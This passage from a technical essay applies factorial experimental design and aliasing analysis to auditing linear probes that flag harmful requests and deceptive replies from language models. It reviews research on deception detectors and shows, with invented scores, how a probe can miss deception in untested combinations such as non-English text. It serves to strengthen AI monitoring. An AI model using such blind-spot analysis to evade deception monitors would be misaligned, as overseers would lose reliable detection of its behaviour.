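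Testing a single combination can also show that the additive assumption is wrong. From the tested half of the harmful-request table, the additive model predicts −2 for harmless requests in plain English, but the true score is +1. The difference of 3 could come from any interaction among harm (A), fiction (B) and language (C), so the tester learns that some concepts interact but not which ones. Harmless requests in plain English are probably common, so they are worth testing early whatever the aliases are.

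### Folding a tested set over

A tester can separate many aliases at once by folding the design over, which means adding, for every tested combination, the one in which every concept takes its other value. For example, the tester would pair a harmful Spanish request framed as fiction with a harmless English request that has no fictional framing. Reversing all the signs changes A but not the product BC, so the two sets together separate β_A from β_BC, as the two halves of the harmful-request table did.

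*Mirror-Image foldover designs*, part of a statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example with five factors in eight runs. Its defining relation is I = ABD = ACE = BCDE. In the eight mirrored runs, the words with an odd number of letters change sign, giving I = −ABD = −ACE = BCDE. Only BCDE is constant across all 16 runs, so the resolution rises from III to IV. The documentation for SAS, a statistics program, gives a similar example with six factors. The first eight runs leave A aliased with CF and DE. After eight mirrored runs are added, no main effect is aliased with a two-way interaction, but the two-way interactions are still aliased with one another.

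The 16 runs for six factors form eight mirrored pairs. The constant and the two-way interactions contribute equally to both scores in a pair, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference depends only on main effects and interactions of three or more concepts. Estimating the six main effects requires only six differences, which leaves two spare. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (2025) uses surplus information of this kind to estimate random variation without first deciding which interactions are real. Someone testing a probe can already estimate random variation from the many texts in each combination, so they could use the two spare differences to look for three-way interactions.

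A second mirror image rarely helps. If every word in the defining relation has an even number of letters, reversing all the signs reproduces the combinations already tested. The tester can instead reverse a single concept. NIST shows that this frees the concept's main effect and all its two-way interactions from every other two-way interaction, while the other main effects stay aliased. For a resolution IV design, the tester only needs to repeat the combinations that have the concept at one value, switching it to the other, which halves the number of added combinations.

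### Six concepts and 64 combinations

Suppose the harm probe's list has six two-valued concepts: harm (A), fiction (B), a language other than English (C), several turns (D), code (E) and formal tone (F). The additive model has 7 coefficients, one for the constant and one for each concept. Adding the 15 pairwise interactions brings the total to 22.

A common design with 16 combinations sets E = ABC and F = BCD. Its defining relation is I = ABCE = BCDF = ADEF, which has resolution IV. The 15 two-way interactions fall into seven aliased groups:

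- AB = CE, AC = BE, AD = EF
- AF = DE, BD = CF, BF = CD
- AE = BC = DF

The tester therefore can't tell whether fiction changes how the probe reads harm (AB) or whether language and code jointly shift its score (CE).

Another design with 16 combinations sets E = BC and F = BD. Its defining relation, I = BCE = BDF = CDEF, gives it a lower resolution, III, but it is the better choice for claims about how well the probe separates harmful from harmless requests. Resolution treats every alias equally, whereas a probe's user often cares about one concept far more than the rest. Here that concept is A, which appears in none of the relation's words, so every background in the set occurs with both kinds of request. A is aliased with nothing simpler than a four-way interaction, and its two-way interactions with nothing simpler than a three-way one. If no interaction involves more than two concepts,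 the 16 combinations cover the gap between harmful and harmless requests on all 32 backgrounds, while the resolution IV design covers it on none.

The resolution III design can't support claims about a fixed threshold in the same way, because B is aliased with CE and DF. When concepts interact in pairs, covering every score takes at least 22 combinations.

| Tested set | Combinations | All scores, if additive | Harm gap, if only pairwise interactions | All scores, if only pairwise interactions |
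|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = ABC, F = BCD | 16 | yes | no | no |
| E = BC, F = BD | 16 | yes | yes | no |
| baseline, each concept alone, each pair | 22 | yes | yes | yes |
| F = ABCDE | 32 | yes | yes | yes |

The last two rows differ greatly in precision. Predicting the score with all six concepts present from the 22-combination set requires large weights, which make the standard error 14.5 times that of a single tested combination. With the 32-combination half fraction, the standard error is 0.83 times that of a single combination for any prediction in the table. This gain in precision is usually worth testing ten more combinations.

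### Why seeing every pair is not enough

Software testers have a method that needs far fewer tests. A pairwise covering array is a list of tests in which every pair of two-valued settings takes all four combinations of values at least once. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the smallest possible sizes. Six settings need only 6 tests to cover every pair and 12 to cover every triple. Six tests also cover every pair among ten settings, and *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) prints an optimal array for that case.

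Their construction gives the following array for the six concepts. The last two columns show two probes, whose scores both start at −1.5. Probe 1 adds 3 for harm, and no other concept changes its score. Probe 2 adds 3 for a language other than English and 3 for several turns, and subtracts 3 for formal tone. Its score does not change with harm.

| Concepts present | Probe 1 | Probe 2 |
|---|---|---|
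| none | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| all six | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| A, B, C | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| A, D, E | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| B, D, F | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| C, E, F | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Both probes are perfectly additive and classify all six combinations correctly, yet one of them does not detect harm at all. An additive model has seven coefficients, but the array provides only five independent scores. The sixth is redundant because, if the concepts' effects are additive, the last four scores must sum to twice the sum of the first two. The array determines none of the six main effects, but adding two combinations, harm alone and fiction alone, would determine all seven coefficients.

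Covering arrays serve a different purpose, which is to find faults triggered by particular combinations of settings. If a program crashes whenever two particular settings are used together, one test containing that pair reveals the fault. Lawrence and colleagues cite evidence that most software errors involve only a few settings. A probe's score, by contrast, is a sum to which every concept in the text may contribute, so a correct score on one text containing a given pair of concepts does not show that the probe handles that pair correctly in other texts.

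A covering array is still a useful first check for large failures. The original harmful-request probe, with score 0.5A + 1.5BC, would misclassify the first combination in the array. This is partly luck, because the half fraction that hid the fault also contained every pair of values. The fault depends on three concepts, so only an array that contains every triple of values is certain to reveal it. The 12-run design from the castings experiment that Wu describes contains every triple for up to 11 concepts. It also determines every main effect under additivity, but it has the partial aliases that misled the original analysis.

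The guarantee also depends on how the tester lists the concepts. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, changes the image and the question together. If the concepts are "image variant" and "text variant", covering every pair means testing every combination of an image variant and a text variant. If the tester splits each variant into a type of change and a strength, a smaller array covers every pair of these finer concepts, but not every pair of variants.

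### A training experiment with half the table

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* uses a half fraction to test five switches: an attention gate (G), the Muon optimiser (M), extra normalisation (S), expert layers (E) and a hybrid attention design (H). The experiment trained 16 of the 32 possible configurations, those with one, three or five switches on (I = GMSEH), and repeated each with a second random seed.

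Expert layers reduced the loss by 0.098 nats on average, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and normalisation by 0.019, while the gate made almost no difference. Because the design has resolution V, each main effect is mixed only with a four-way interaction (G = MSEH) and each pairwise interaction only with a three-way one (GM = SEH). The second seed showed that random variation was only about a sixth of what the initial analysis had suggested, but it could not separate any of these mixed effects.

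The experiment also included a baseline run with every switch off, which lies outside the chosen half and can be used to test the assumption that complex interactions are negligible. Under a model with only pairwise interactions, the published contrasts for the first seed predict that adding the gate to this baseline will raise the loss by 0.0007. Adding it lowered the loss by 0.019. The paper reports this benefit but does not compare it with the prediction. The discrepancy of about 0.02 is nearly four times its standard error, if the runs' errors are independent.

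Interactions of three or more switches therefore seem to matter at this corner of the table. They could all be small, because 16 of them contribute to the discrepancy. The result depends on a single baseline run, so repeating that run would be a sensible next step.

The same model predicts that removing the gate from the configuration with all five switches on would reduce the loss by 0.0026, less than the prediction's standard error. The experiment did not include the resulting configuration. Because the model's prediction for the baseline failed, a builder deciding whether to drop the gate should train that configuration.

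### Letting chance choose the combinations

A tester can also choose combinations at random. In *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025) study experiments in which each unit receives each treatment independently with a chosen probability. They prove that a probability of one half for every treatment is close to optimal for estimating all interactions up to any given order. To test a probe this way, the tester would flip a coin for each concept to decide whether to include it in a text, and repeat this for every text.

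Random selection loses little precision when there are enough units. In a simulation with eight treatments, 64 units and no interactions, the average squared error was 0.16 for random assignment and 0.14 for a fractional factorial design. When there are several rounds of testing, Shyamal and colleagues adjust the selection probabilities to make up for combinations that earlier rounds happened to miss. The adjustment helped noticeably when each round had few units but made little difference when each had many.

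Their result also implies that sampling from chat logs is inefficient, because many concepts are rare there. If a concept occurs in 5% of texts, estimating its main effect takes about 5.3 times as many texts as it would if half the texts contained it. Estimating the interaction of two such concepts takes about 28 times as many if they occur independently. A tester who generates texts can avoid this by making rare concepts common.

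Random sets also contain many partial aliases. *Summary of effect aliasing structure (SEAS)* (Phoa, Chou and Woods, 2018) summarises these using the same correlation as Wu, but ignores its sign. Each group of concepts gets one value, such as the correlation between A and BC for the group A, B and C. The paper reports the largest value, the average squared value and the share of groups with any aliasing, separately for each group size. This detail can matter because two of the paper's designs have the same resolution on a common scale for irregular designs, but only one contains two-way interactions that are completely aliased with each other. A tester could draw several random sets and keep the one with the smallest correlations for groups that affect the claim.

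### Separating aliases without new tests

Wu's conditional main effects sometimes make it possible to choose between aliased explanations from the existing scores alone. In the design with I = ABCD, the columns for AB and CD are identical, but the columns for "the effect of A when B is present" and "the effect of C when D is present" differ, with a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the measured coefficients are 1.5 for A, 1.5 for AB = CD and zero for everything else. A single conditional effect, that the probe responds to harm only in fiction, explains both nonzero coefficients, while the alternative needs two separate effects, A and CD.

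Wu's method selects the shorter explanation, on the assumption that few effects are active. It also relies on effect hierarchy and on heredity, the assumption that interactions tend to involve concepts with main effects of their own. If those assumptions are wrong, the tester can't correct the mistake from the data. In the four-concept version of the harmful-request probe, where D stood for several turns, the tester could not separate BC from AD. Under heredity, the tester would choose AD, because harm (A) is the only one of the four concepts with a main effect, but the true interaction is BC.

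The method is therefore more useful for choosing the next test than for replacing it. For example, the tested half doesn't include a harmless request in plain English over several turns. This combination should score −2 if the interaction is AD and +1 if it is BC, so testing it would show which interaction is present, as long as these are the only two candidates.

### Looking for combinations that a model will get wrong

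All of these methods choose combinations for what they reveal about a formula. A tester might instead want to find failures as quickly as possible. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank untested combinations by how much the directions for their concepts overlap inside the model. They expect overlapping directions to interfere, making it harder for the model to use the concepts together. For two concepts, the ranking depends on the absolute cosine similarity between their directions. For three or more, it depends on the highest average overlap that any one direction has with the others.

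They first tried the method on SCAN, a synthetic task in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained small transformers on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. In every model with accuracy between 20% and 99%, ranking commands by overlap found errors better than a random order did. For individual commands, overlap correlated only weakly with correctness, no more strongly than −0.28.

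They then tested Llama 3.2 3B on two-hop questions, such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" They took one direction from "author of 1984" and another from "birthyear of George Orwell", and kept only questions where the model could answer both parts.

| Two-hop questions | Correlation of overlap with accuracy |
|---|---|
| grouped into bins by overlap | −0.855 |
| individual questions | −0.210 |
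| individual questions, without centring | +0.178 |

The first figure is large because averaging within bins cancels most other causes of error. For a single question, overlap explains only about 4% of the variation in correctness. The ranking can help a tester choose a batch of difficult questions, but it is a weak predictor for any single one.

The last row concerns centring. Activations cluster by prompt type and task, and Lu and colleagues subtract each cluster's average before measuring overlap. Without this step, the correlation has the wrong sign. They identified the clusters by looking at plots, so another user could choose different ones. They also used 10% of the data to select the layer, so a user needs some results on combined questions before the method can rank the rest.

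For factual questions in ten languages other than English, researchers measured how much the direction of the English question overlapped with a set of directions typical of the target language. Ranking questions by this overlap found errors better than chance in every language, but the benefit varied. Average precision, which for a random order equals the share of wrong answers, rose from 0.22 to 0.42 in Dutch but only from 0.71 to 0.77 in Korean. Across 20 topics within each language, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.66 in Japanese and −0.06 in Vietnamese, and it was statistically significant in only three of the ten languages. It was also weak when they pooled the languages, so overlap is better for choosing questions within a language than for choosing a language to test.

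### What it would take to use overlap for probes

Adversarial Concept Search predicts the model's errors rather than a probe's. Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals showed that a model can answer wrongly while a probe correctly reads the relevant concept from its activations.

Overlap between two concepts' directions is also the wrong measure for predicting whether they interact. Suppose role-play adds the vector b to the activations, and a probe has weights w. Role-play then changes every score by w·b. This is a main effect, which a tester can measure using role-play alone. An interaction arises only when the double difference of the activations has a component along w, and the angle between the two concepts' directions does not determine that component.

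Other research on probes instead measures the overlap between two probes for the same concept. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), truth probes transferred only between tasks where their weight vectors pointed in similar directions, so high overlap is a good sign here. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data predicts a probe's AUROC in a new domain with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports the same pattern in eight conditions across models, layers and concepts.

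That weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. The result therefore means that a probe works in a new domain when its scores largely agree with those of a probe trained there. Training the second probe requires labelled texts from the new domain, which a tester could use to measure the first probe's accuracy directly. So the weighted cosine helps to explain transfer, but testers can't use it to choose among combinations without labelled texts.

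To justify using overlap for probes, researchers would have to show that it predicts the size of double differences in probe scores better than the concepts' main effects alone do. If the correlation were as weak as the −0.21 for individual two-hop questions, a study would need about 175 pairs of concepts for an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming the pairs are independent. Twenty concepts form 190 pairs, and researchers could estimate all their interactions from one set of at least 211 well-chosen combinations if three-way interactions were negligible.

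## A worked audit of one probe

Suppose a team has trained a linear probe to flag deceptive replies from a language model and wants to know where it can rely on the probe. The team lists four concepts in this order: deception, role-play, first person and non-English text. A four-digit code marks each concept 1 for yes or 0 for no, so 1010 is a deceptive first-person reply in English with no role-play. "Plain" text is in the third person with no role-play. The team has tested six of the 16 combinations. All scores for this probe are invented.

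| Code | Reply | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | honest, plain, English | −3 |
| 1000 | deceptive, plain, English | +3 |
| 0010 | honest, first person, English | −2 |
| 1010 | deceptive, first person, English | +4 |
| 0101 | honest, role-play, non-English | −1 |
| 1101 | deceptive, role-play, non-English | +1 |

The probe flags a reply when its score is above 0, so the average score is on the correct side of 0 in all six rows. The team could easily claim that its probe works in the first person, in role-play and in other languages.

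### What the list leaves out

One could object that four concepts are too few, since von Klinski and colleagues expect many more confounding concepts than the three they tested. No calculation can reveal a concept that nobody listed, and the harm from omitting one depends on how it varied in the tests.

An unlisted concept causes the aliases described earlier if it never varied or always accompanied deception. If it varied at random within each combination, as the topic of a text usually can, it can line up with deception only by chance, and the scores average over its values. A team can therefore guard against some unlisted concepts by mixing topics, lengths and sources within every row.

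Other concepts can easily accompany deception in a probe's training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B using 306 true facts. Each fact appeared under two system prompts, one describing an honest assistant and one a deceptive assistant. Bajwa and Poesio excluded the prompt's own tokens because they contain the label. But the activations for later tokens depend on everything before them, so the word "deceptive" may still influence the probe's input. They base their conclusions on other datasets because tests on data similar to the training set can't separate a behaviour from its correlates.

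Their sycophancy data avoids one such alias by design. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the reply agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that detects only agreement gets those examples wrong.

A team that wants to extend its list might start with prompt wording. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the choice of system prompt explained far more of the variance in probe performance than the choice of training data, which explained only 2.5%.

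### Role-play and language move together

Role-play and non-English text have the same value in all six tested rows, so the additive model can estimate the sum of their effects but not either effect alone. Any weighted sum of the tested rows also gives the two concepts equal values. Even if the concepts are additive, the finding therefore covers only two of the ten untested combinations, 0111 and 1111, which are the honest and deceptive first-person replies in non-English role-play. The other eight are not covered because they have role-play in English or non-English text without role-play.

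The tests also show that additivity fails, because the gap between deceptive and honest replies is 6 in both plain English and first-person English but only 2 in non-English role-play.

This failure makes the two covered predictions unreliable as well. For 0111, the team can take the honest score in non-English role-play and add the effect of the first person, which gives −1 + 1 = 0. It can also start from the deceptive score in the same setting, add the same 1 and subtract the English gap of 6, which gives −4. Under additivity, the two results should agree. The calculation that gives 0 is safer because it uses only honest replies and doesn't depend on the gap being constant.

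It is still unclear whether role-play, the change of language, or the combination of the two reduces the gap, because the six scores fit all three explanations equally well.

### When the labels are uncertain

Mistaken labels could also reduce the gap. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they would need, ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. If a share e of each group really belongs in the other group, a true gap of g appears as

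(1 − 2e)·g

If a third of the labels are wrong, a true gap of 6 therefore looks like a gap of 2. If the true averages were −3 and +3 and a third of the texts in each group were swapped, the measured averages would be −1 and +1, as in the table. In that case, the probe would work as well in non-English role-play as in plain English.

The team can check for this because swapped labels also widen the spread of scores. If scores normally have a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier examples, a group with a third of its labels wrong would have a standard deviation of about 3.5. A standard deviation near 2 would count against this explanation.

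Other disagreements are about definitions, such as whether a reply is deceptive when a character in a story sincerely states something false. Von Klinski and colleagues count such a reply as a lie whenever it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant. A team that judges sincerity by the character's beliefs would label many of the same texts honest, so the same probe would get different role-play scores.

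The two test sets that Bajwa and Poesio use for deception also define it differently. In one, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same reply word for word, and only background information in the system prompt determines whether it is deceptive. In the other, the situation is the same and the replies differ. A team that uses both kinds of example should list the kind of deception as a separate concept.

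A value such as "non-English" can also be too broad. Suppose half the non-English texts are Spanish and half are Korean. A gap of 2 could then be the average of 4 in Spanish and 0 in Korean, and the probe would be useless in Korean. Splitting the value into separate languages reveals the problem but makes the table larger.

### Testing role-play in English

To separate role-play from language, the team tests role-play in English.

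| Code | Reply | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0100 | honest, role-play, English | −1 |
| 1100 | deceptive, role-play, English | +5 |

In English role-play the gap is still 6, because role-play alone adds 2 to both scores. Within role-play, changing from English to another language leaves the honest average at −1 but lowers the deceptive average from +5 to +1, which reduces the gap to 2. The tests don't show whether the gap shrinks in all non-English text or only in non-English role-play.

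Both of these combinations could be written, but some cannot. Jayabahu wanted to know whether the wording of an instruction or the deceptive behaviour it produced made a truth probe give inverted results. A clean test would keep the text fixed and change the behaviour. But Jayabahu's probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered, where identical text always produces identical activations. An attempt with closely matched wording also changed the behaviour, lowering the deception rate from about 80% to between 56% and 59%. Jayabahu notes that a clean test would need a probe at another position or an intervention while the model is writing.

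An impossible combination matters less for prediction than for explanation. If every non-English conversation on a company's platform were a role-play game, the company would never need a score for plain non-English text. It could use the measured scores for non-English role-play and ignore the alias between language and role-play, but it could not claim that language was the cause. A combination that is only rare or hard to write still matters for prediction, because the monitor may have to score it.

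### Predicting the other eight combinations

With eight combinations tested, the team can fit one additive formula to the honest scores and another to the deceptive ones. Let B be 1 for role-play, C be 1 for first person, and D be 1 for non-English text.

honest score = −3 + 2B + C

deceptive score = 3 + 2B + C − 4D

The coefficient of D in the honest formula is zero. These formulas allow deception to interact with any of the other concepts, but they assume that role-play, first person and language don't interact with one another within either honest or deceptive replies.

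| Untested background | Honest | Deceptive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain, non-English | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| first person, non-English | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| first person, role-play, English | 0 | +6 | 6 |
| first person, role-play, non-English | 0 | +2 | 2 |

The tests determine the gaps if no interaction involves more than two concepts. As with the truth probe, determining the scores requires a stronger assumption.

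Without a three-way interaction, deceptive replies in plain non-English text must average 2 higher than honest ones, but they need not average −1. Honest replies could average −1 and deceptive ones +1, and the probe would then be right on average. Predicting −1 for deceptive replies also requires assuming that role-play and language do not interact.

If that assumption holds, the probe misses most deception in plain non-English text. With an average of −1, a standard deviation of 2 and normally distributed scores, it would fail to flag 69% of deceptive replies. The eight tests don't reveal this failure, because all eight averages have the correct sign.

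Three of the predicted averages are exactly 0, so the probe would flag about half of those replies. Honest first-person role-play in English would therefore produce many false alarms, even though the gap there is 6 and the AUROC would be about 0.98. Bajwa and Poesio report AUROC because they think no threshold is comparable between familiar and new kinds of data, but a monitor with one fixed threshold would still produce these false alarms.

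These predictions need testing because the existing scores can't be used to check their assumptions. Each formula has four coefficients and fits four scores exactly, and the eight tests contain no complete block of four for any pair among role-play, first person and language. Even a small error in the assumption could change a prediction's sign. The prediction of −1 is 3 − 5 + 1, from the scores for deceptive replies in plain English, English role-play and non-English role-play. If role-play and language had a double difference below −1 among deceptive replies, the true average would be positive.

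### Two combinations that would settle it

The team should next test honest and deceptive replies in plain non-English text (0001 and 1001). These scores would complete the role-play and language block for third-person replies.

| Result for 0001 and 1001 | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −3 and −1 | language reduces the gap without role-play, and the probe misses deception |
| −1 and +1 | language reduces the gap, but both averages have the correct sign |
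| −3 and +3 | the gap shrinks only when language and role-play occur together |

A gap between 2 and 6 would mean that language alone accounts for part of the reduction and its combination with role-play for the rest. The team needs both scores because deceptive replies could score +1 whether the gap is 2 or 6.

Ten texts in each combination are enough to tell a gap of 2 from a gap of 6, because the gap then has a standard error of about 0.9 and the two values are about 4.5 standard errors apart. Estimating where an average falls relative to the threshold takes more texts. With 100 texts, the average's 95% interval is about ±0.4.

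Six combinations would then remain, all in the first person. Predictions for them would still assume that the first person doesn't interact with role-play or language. Honest first-person role-play in English would be a sensible combination to test next, because its predicted average is on the threshold and many users may write such text.

### What a random held-out sample can show

A sceptic might prefer to skip the table and test the probe on a random sample of texts held out from training. This would estimate the average error without assuming additivity or listing concepts. The sample would also include concepts nobody thought of, in whatever proportions they occur.

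The estimate applies only to texts with the same mix of combinations. Suppose the team's collection is 45% honest and 45% deceptive replies in plain English, plus 5% of each in non-English role-play. With the assumed spread, the probe misclassifies 6.7% of the plain English replies and 31% of the role-play replies, or 9.1% overall. A random sample of 1,000 texts would estimate the overall rate to within about 1.8 percentage points. If someone then uses the probe on equal numbers of honest and deceptive replies in plain non-English text, and the predictions of −3 and −1 are right, the error rate will be 38%.

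The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns that validating an explanation only on the distribution that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. It recommends controlled changes that preserve the supposed mechanism while breaking competing shortcuts. Jayabahu's frozen and refitted probes are a measured example of the problem, since only the rival questions distinguished them.

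When a monitor's future traffic resembles its sample, the held-out error is the better guide to overall performance. The table is more useful when the mix of combinations may change or when errors on a rare combination would be serious. A team can also combine the two by measuring the error rate for each combination and weighting it by expected traffic. This requires an error rate for every common combination, so gaps in the table still matter.

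### The scope statement

Readers should be able to see all this without repeating the calculations. After eight tests, the probe's published result could include the following statement.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Finding | With fixed weights and a threshold of 0, the probe gives deceptive replies a positive average score and honest replies a negative one in every combination tested. |
| Tested | Honest and deceptive replies in plain English, first-person English, third-person English role-play, and third-person role-play in Spanish and Korean. |
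| Covered if no interaction involves more than two concepts | The gap between deceptive and honest averages. It is 2 for non-English text without role-play, in either person, and for first-person role-play in those languages. It is 6 for first-person role-play in English. |
| Covered if role-play, first person and language also do not interact with one another | The average scores of the eight untested combinations. Deceptive replies in plain non-English text are predicted at −1, which the probe would miss. Three other averages are predicted at 0. |
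| Not covered | Scores in other languages, in conversations of several turns, or for other kinds of deception. Any use with another model version, layer or set of probe weights. |
| Next tests | Honest and deceptive replies in plain non-English text. |

The statement should come with the table of scores, the number of texts in each row and the rule used to label deception. Readers can then apply a different assumption or threshold. The "not covered" row can't be complete, so it should list the properties that the probe's users are likely to change.

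### Beside the causal account

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use causal theory to address the same problem. They ask researchers to name the exact quantity they want to know (the estimand) and to state which explanations their evidence can't distinguish (an equivalence class). They sort claims into three levels: associations between observations, interventions that show what happens after a change, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one level doesn't justify claims at a higher one.

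Aliased explanations belong to one equivalence class in this sense. Joshi and colleagues describe a feature labelled "honesty" based on texts where honesty and formality vary together. The feature could equally be called "formality", so they recommend reporting the label together with the set of texts that produced it. They also note that when sentiment and topic always change together, a method can't recover either one separately. Role-play and language also always changed together in the team's six original tests.

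Unlike the scope statement, their account distinguishes information that a probe can read from information that the model uses. Even if a probe passed all 16 combinations, that would not show that the model relies on the probe's direction when it deceives.

An audit of a probe's scores can't be reused as an audit of steering with the same direction. The deception direction in *Rift* detected lies well, but adding it to the activations for honest answers produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from the activations for lies never restored the truth. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression gave better deception detectors, while difference-in-means gave better steering vectors.

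Joshi and colleagues discuss transportability, the conditions under which a causal result holds in a new setting, and say that interpretability research has largely not adopted it. They don't provide a procedure for deciding which untested combinations follow from a given set of tests. For the deception probe, the alias calculation supplies this missing detail by identifying the interactions that must be absent, predicting −1 for one combination and selecting two tests that could prove the prediction wrong.

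Their paper also includes a checklist on which authors state the estimand, the level of evidence, the alternatives that their tests didn't rule out, and the settings to which the claim applies "and not beyond". The scope statement can supply the last two items. The checklist's example limits a claim to English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, excluding other languages, larger models and other tasks. That is safer than an unlimited claim, but it treats all untested settings alike. The scope statement separates the combinations for which the claim follows under a stated assumption from those for which it doesn't follow at all.

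Joshi and colleagues offer some evidence that authors need such help. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, they judged that 53.5% of claims were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method had shown. The figure depends heavily on the annotator. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original judgements with human oversight, and when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the figure fell to 41.9%. Across seven language models, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The study assessed wording, so it doesn't show that the findings themselves were wrong.

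Both approaches still need a test on real probes, with predictions recorded before anyone measures the new combinations. Joshi and colleagues leave such validation of their framework to future work. To test the alias calculation, a team could publish a table of predictions like the one for the eight untested combinations, then measure those combinations and count how many predictions fell within their stated error.
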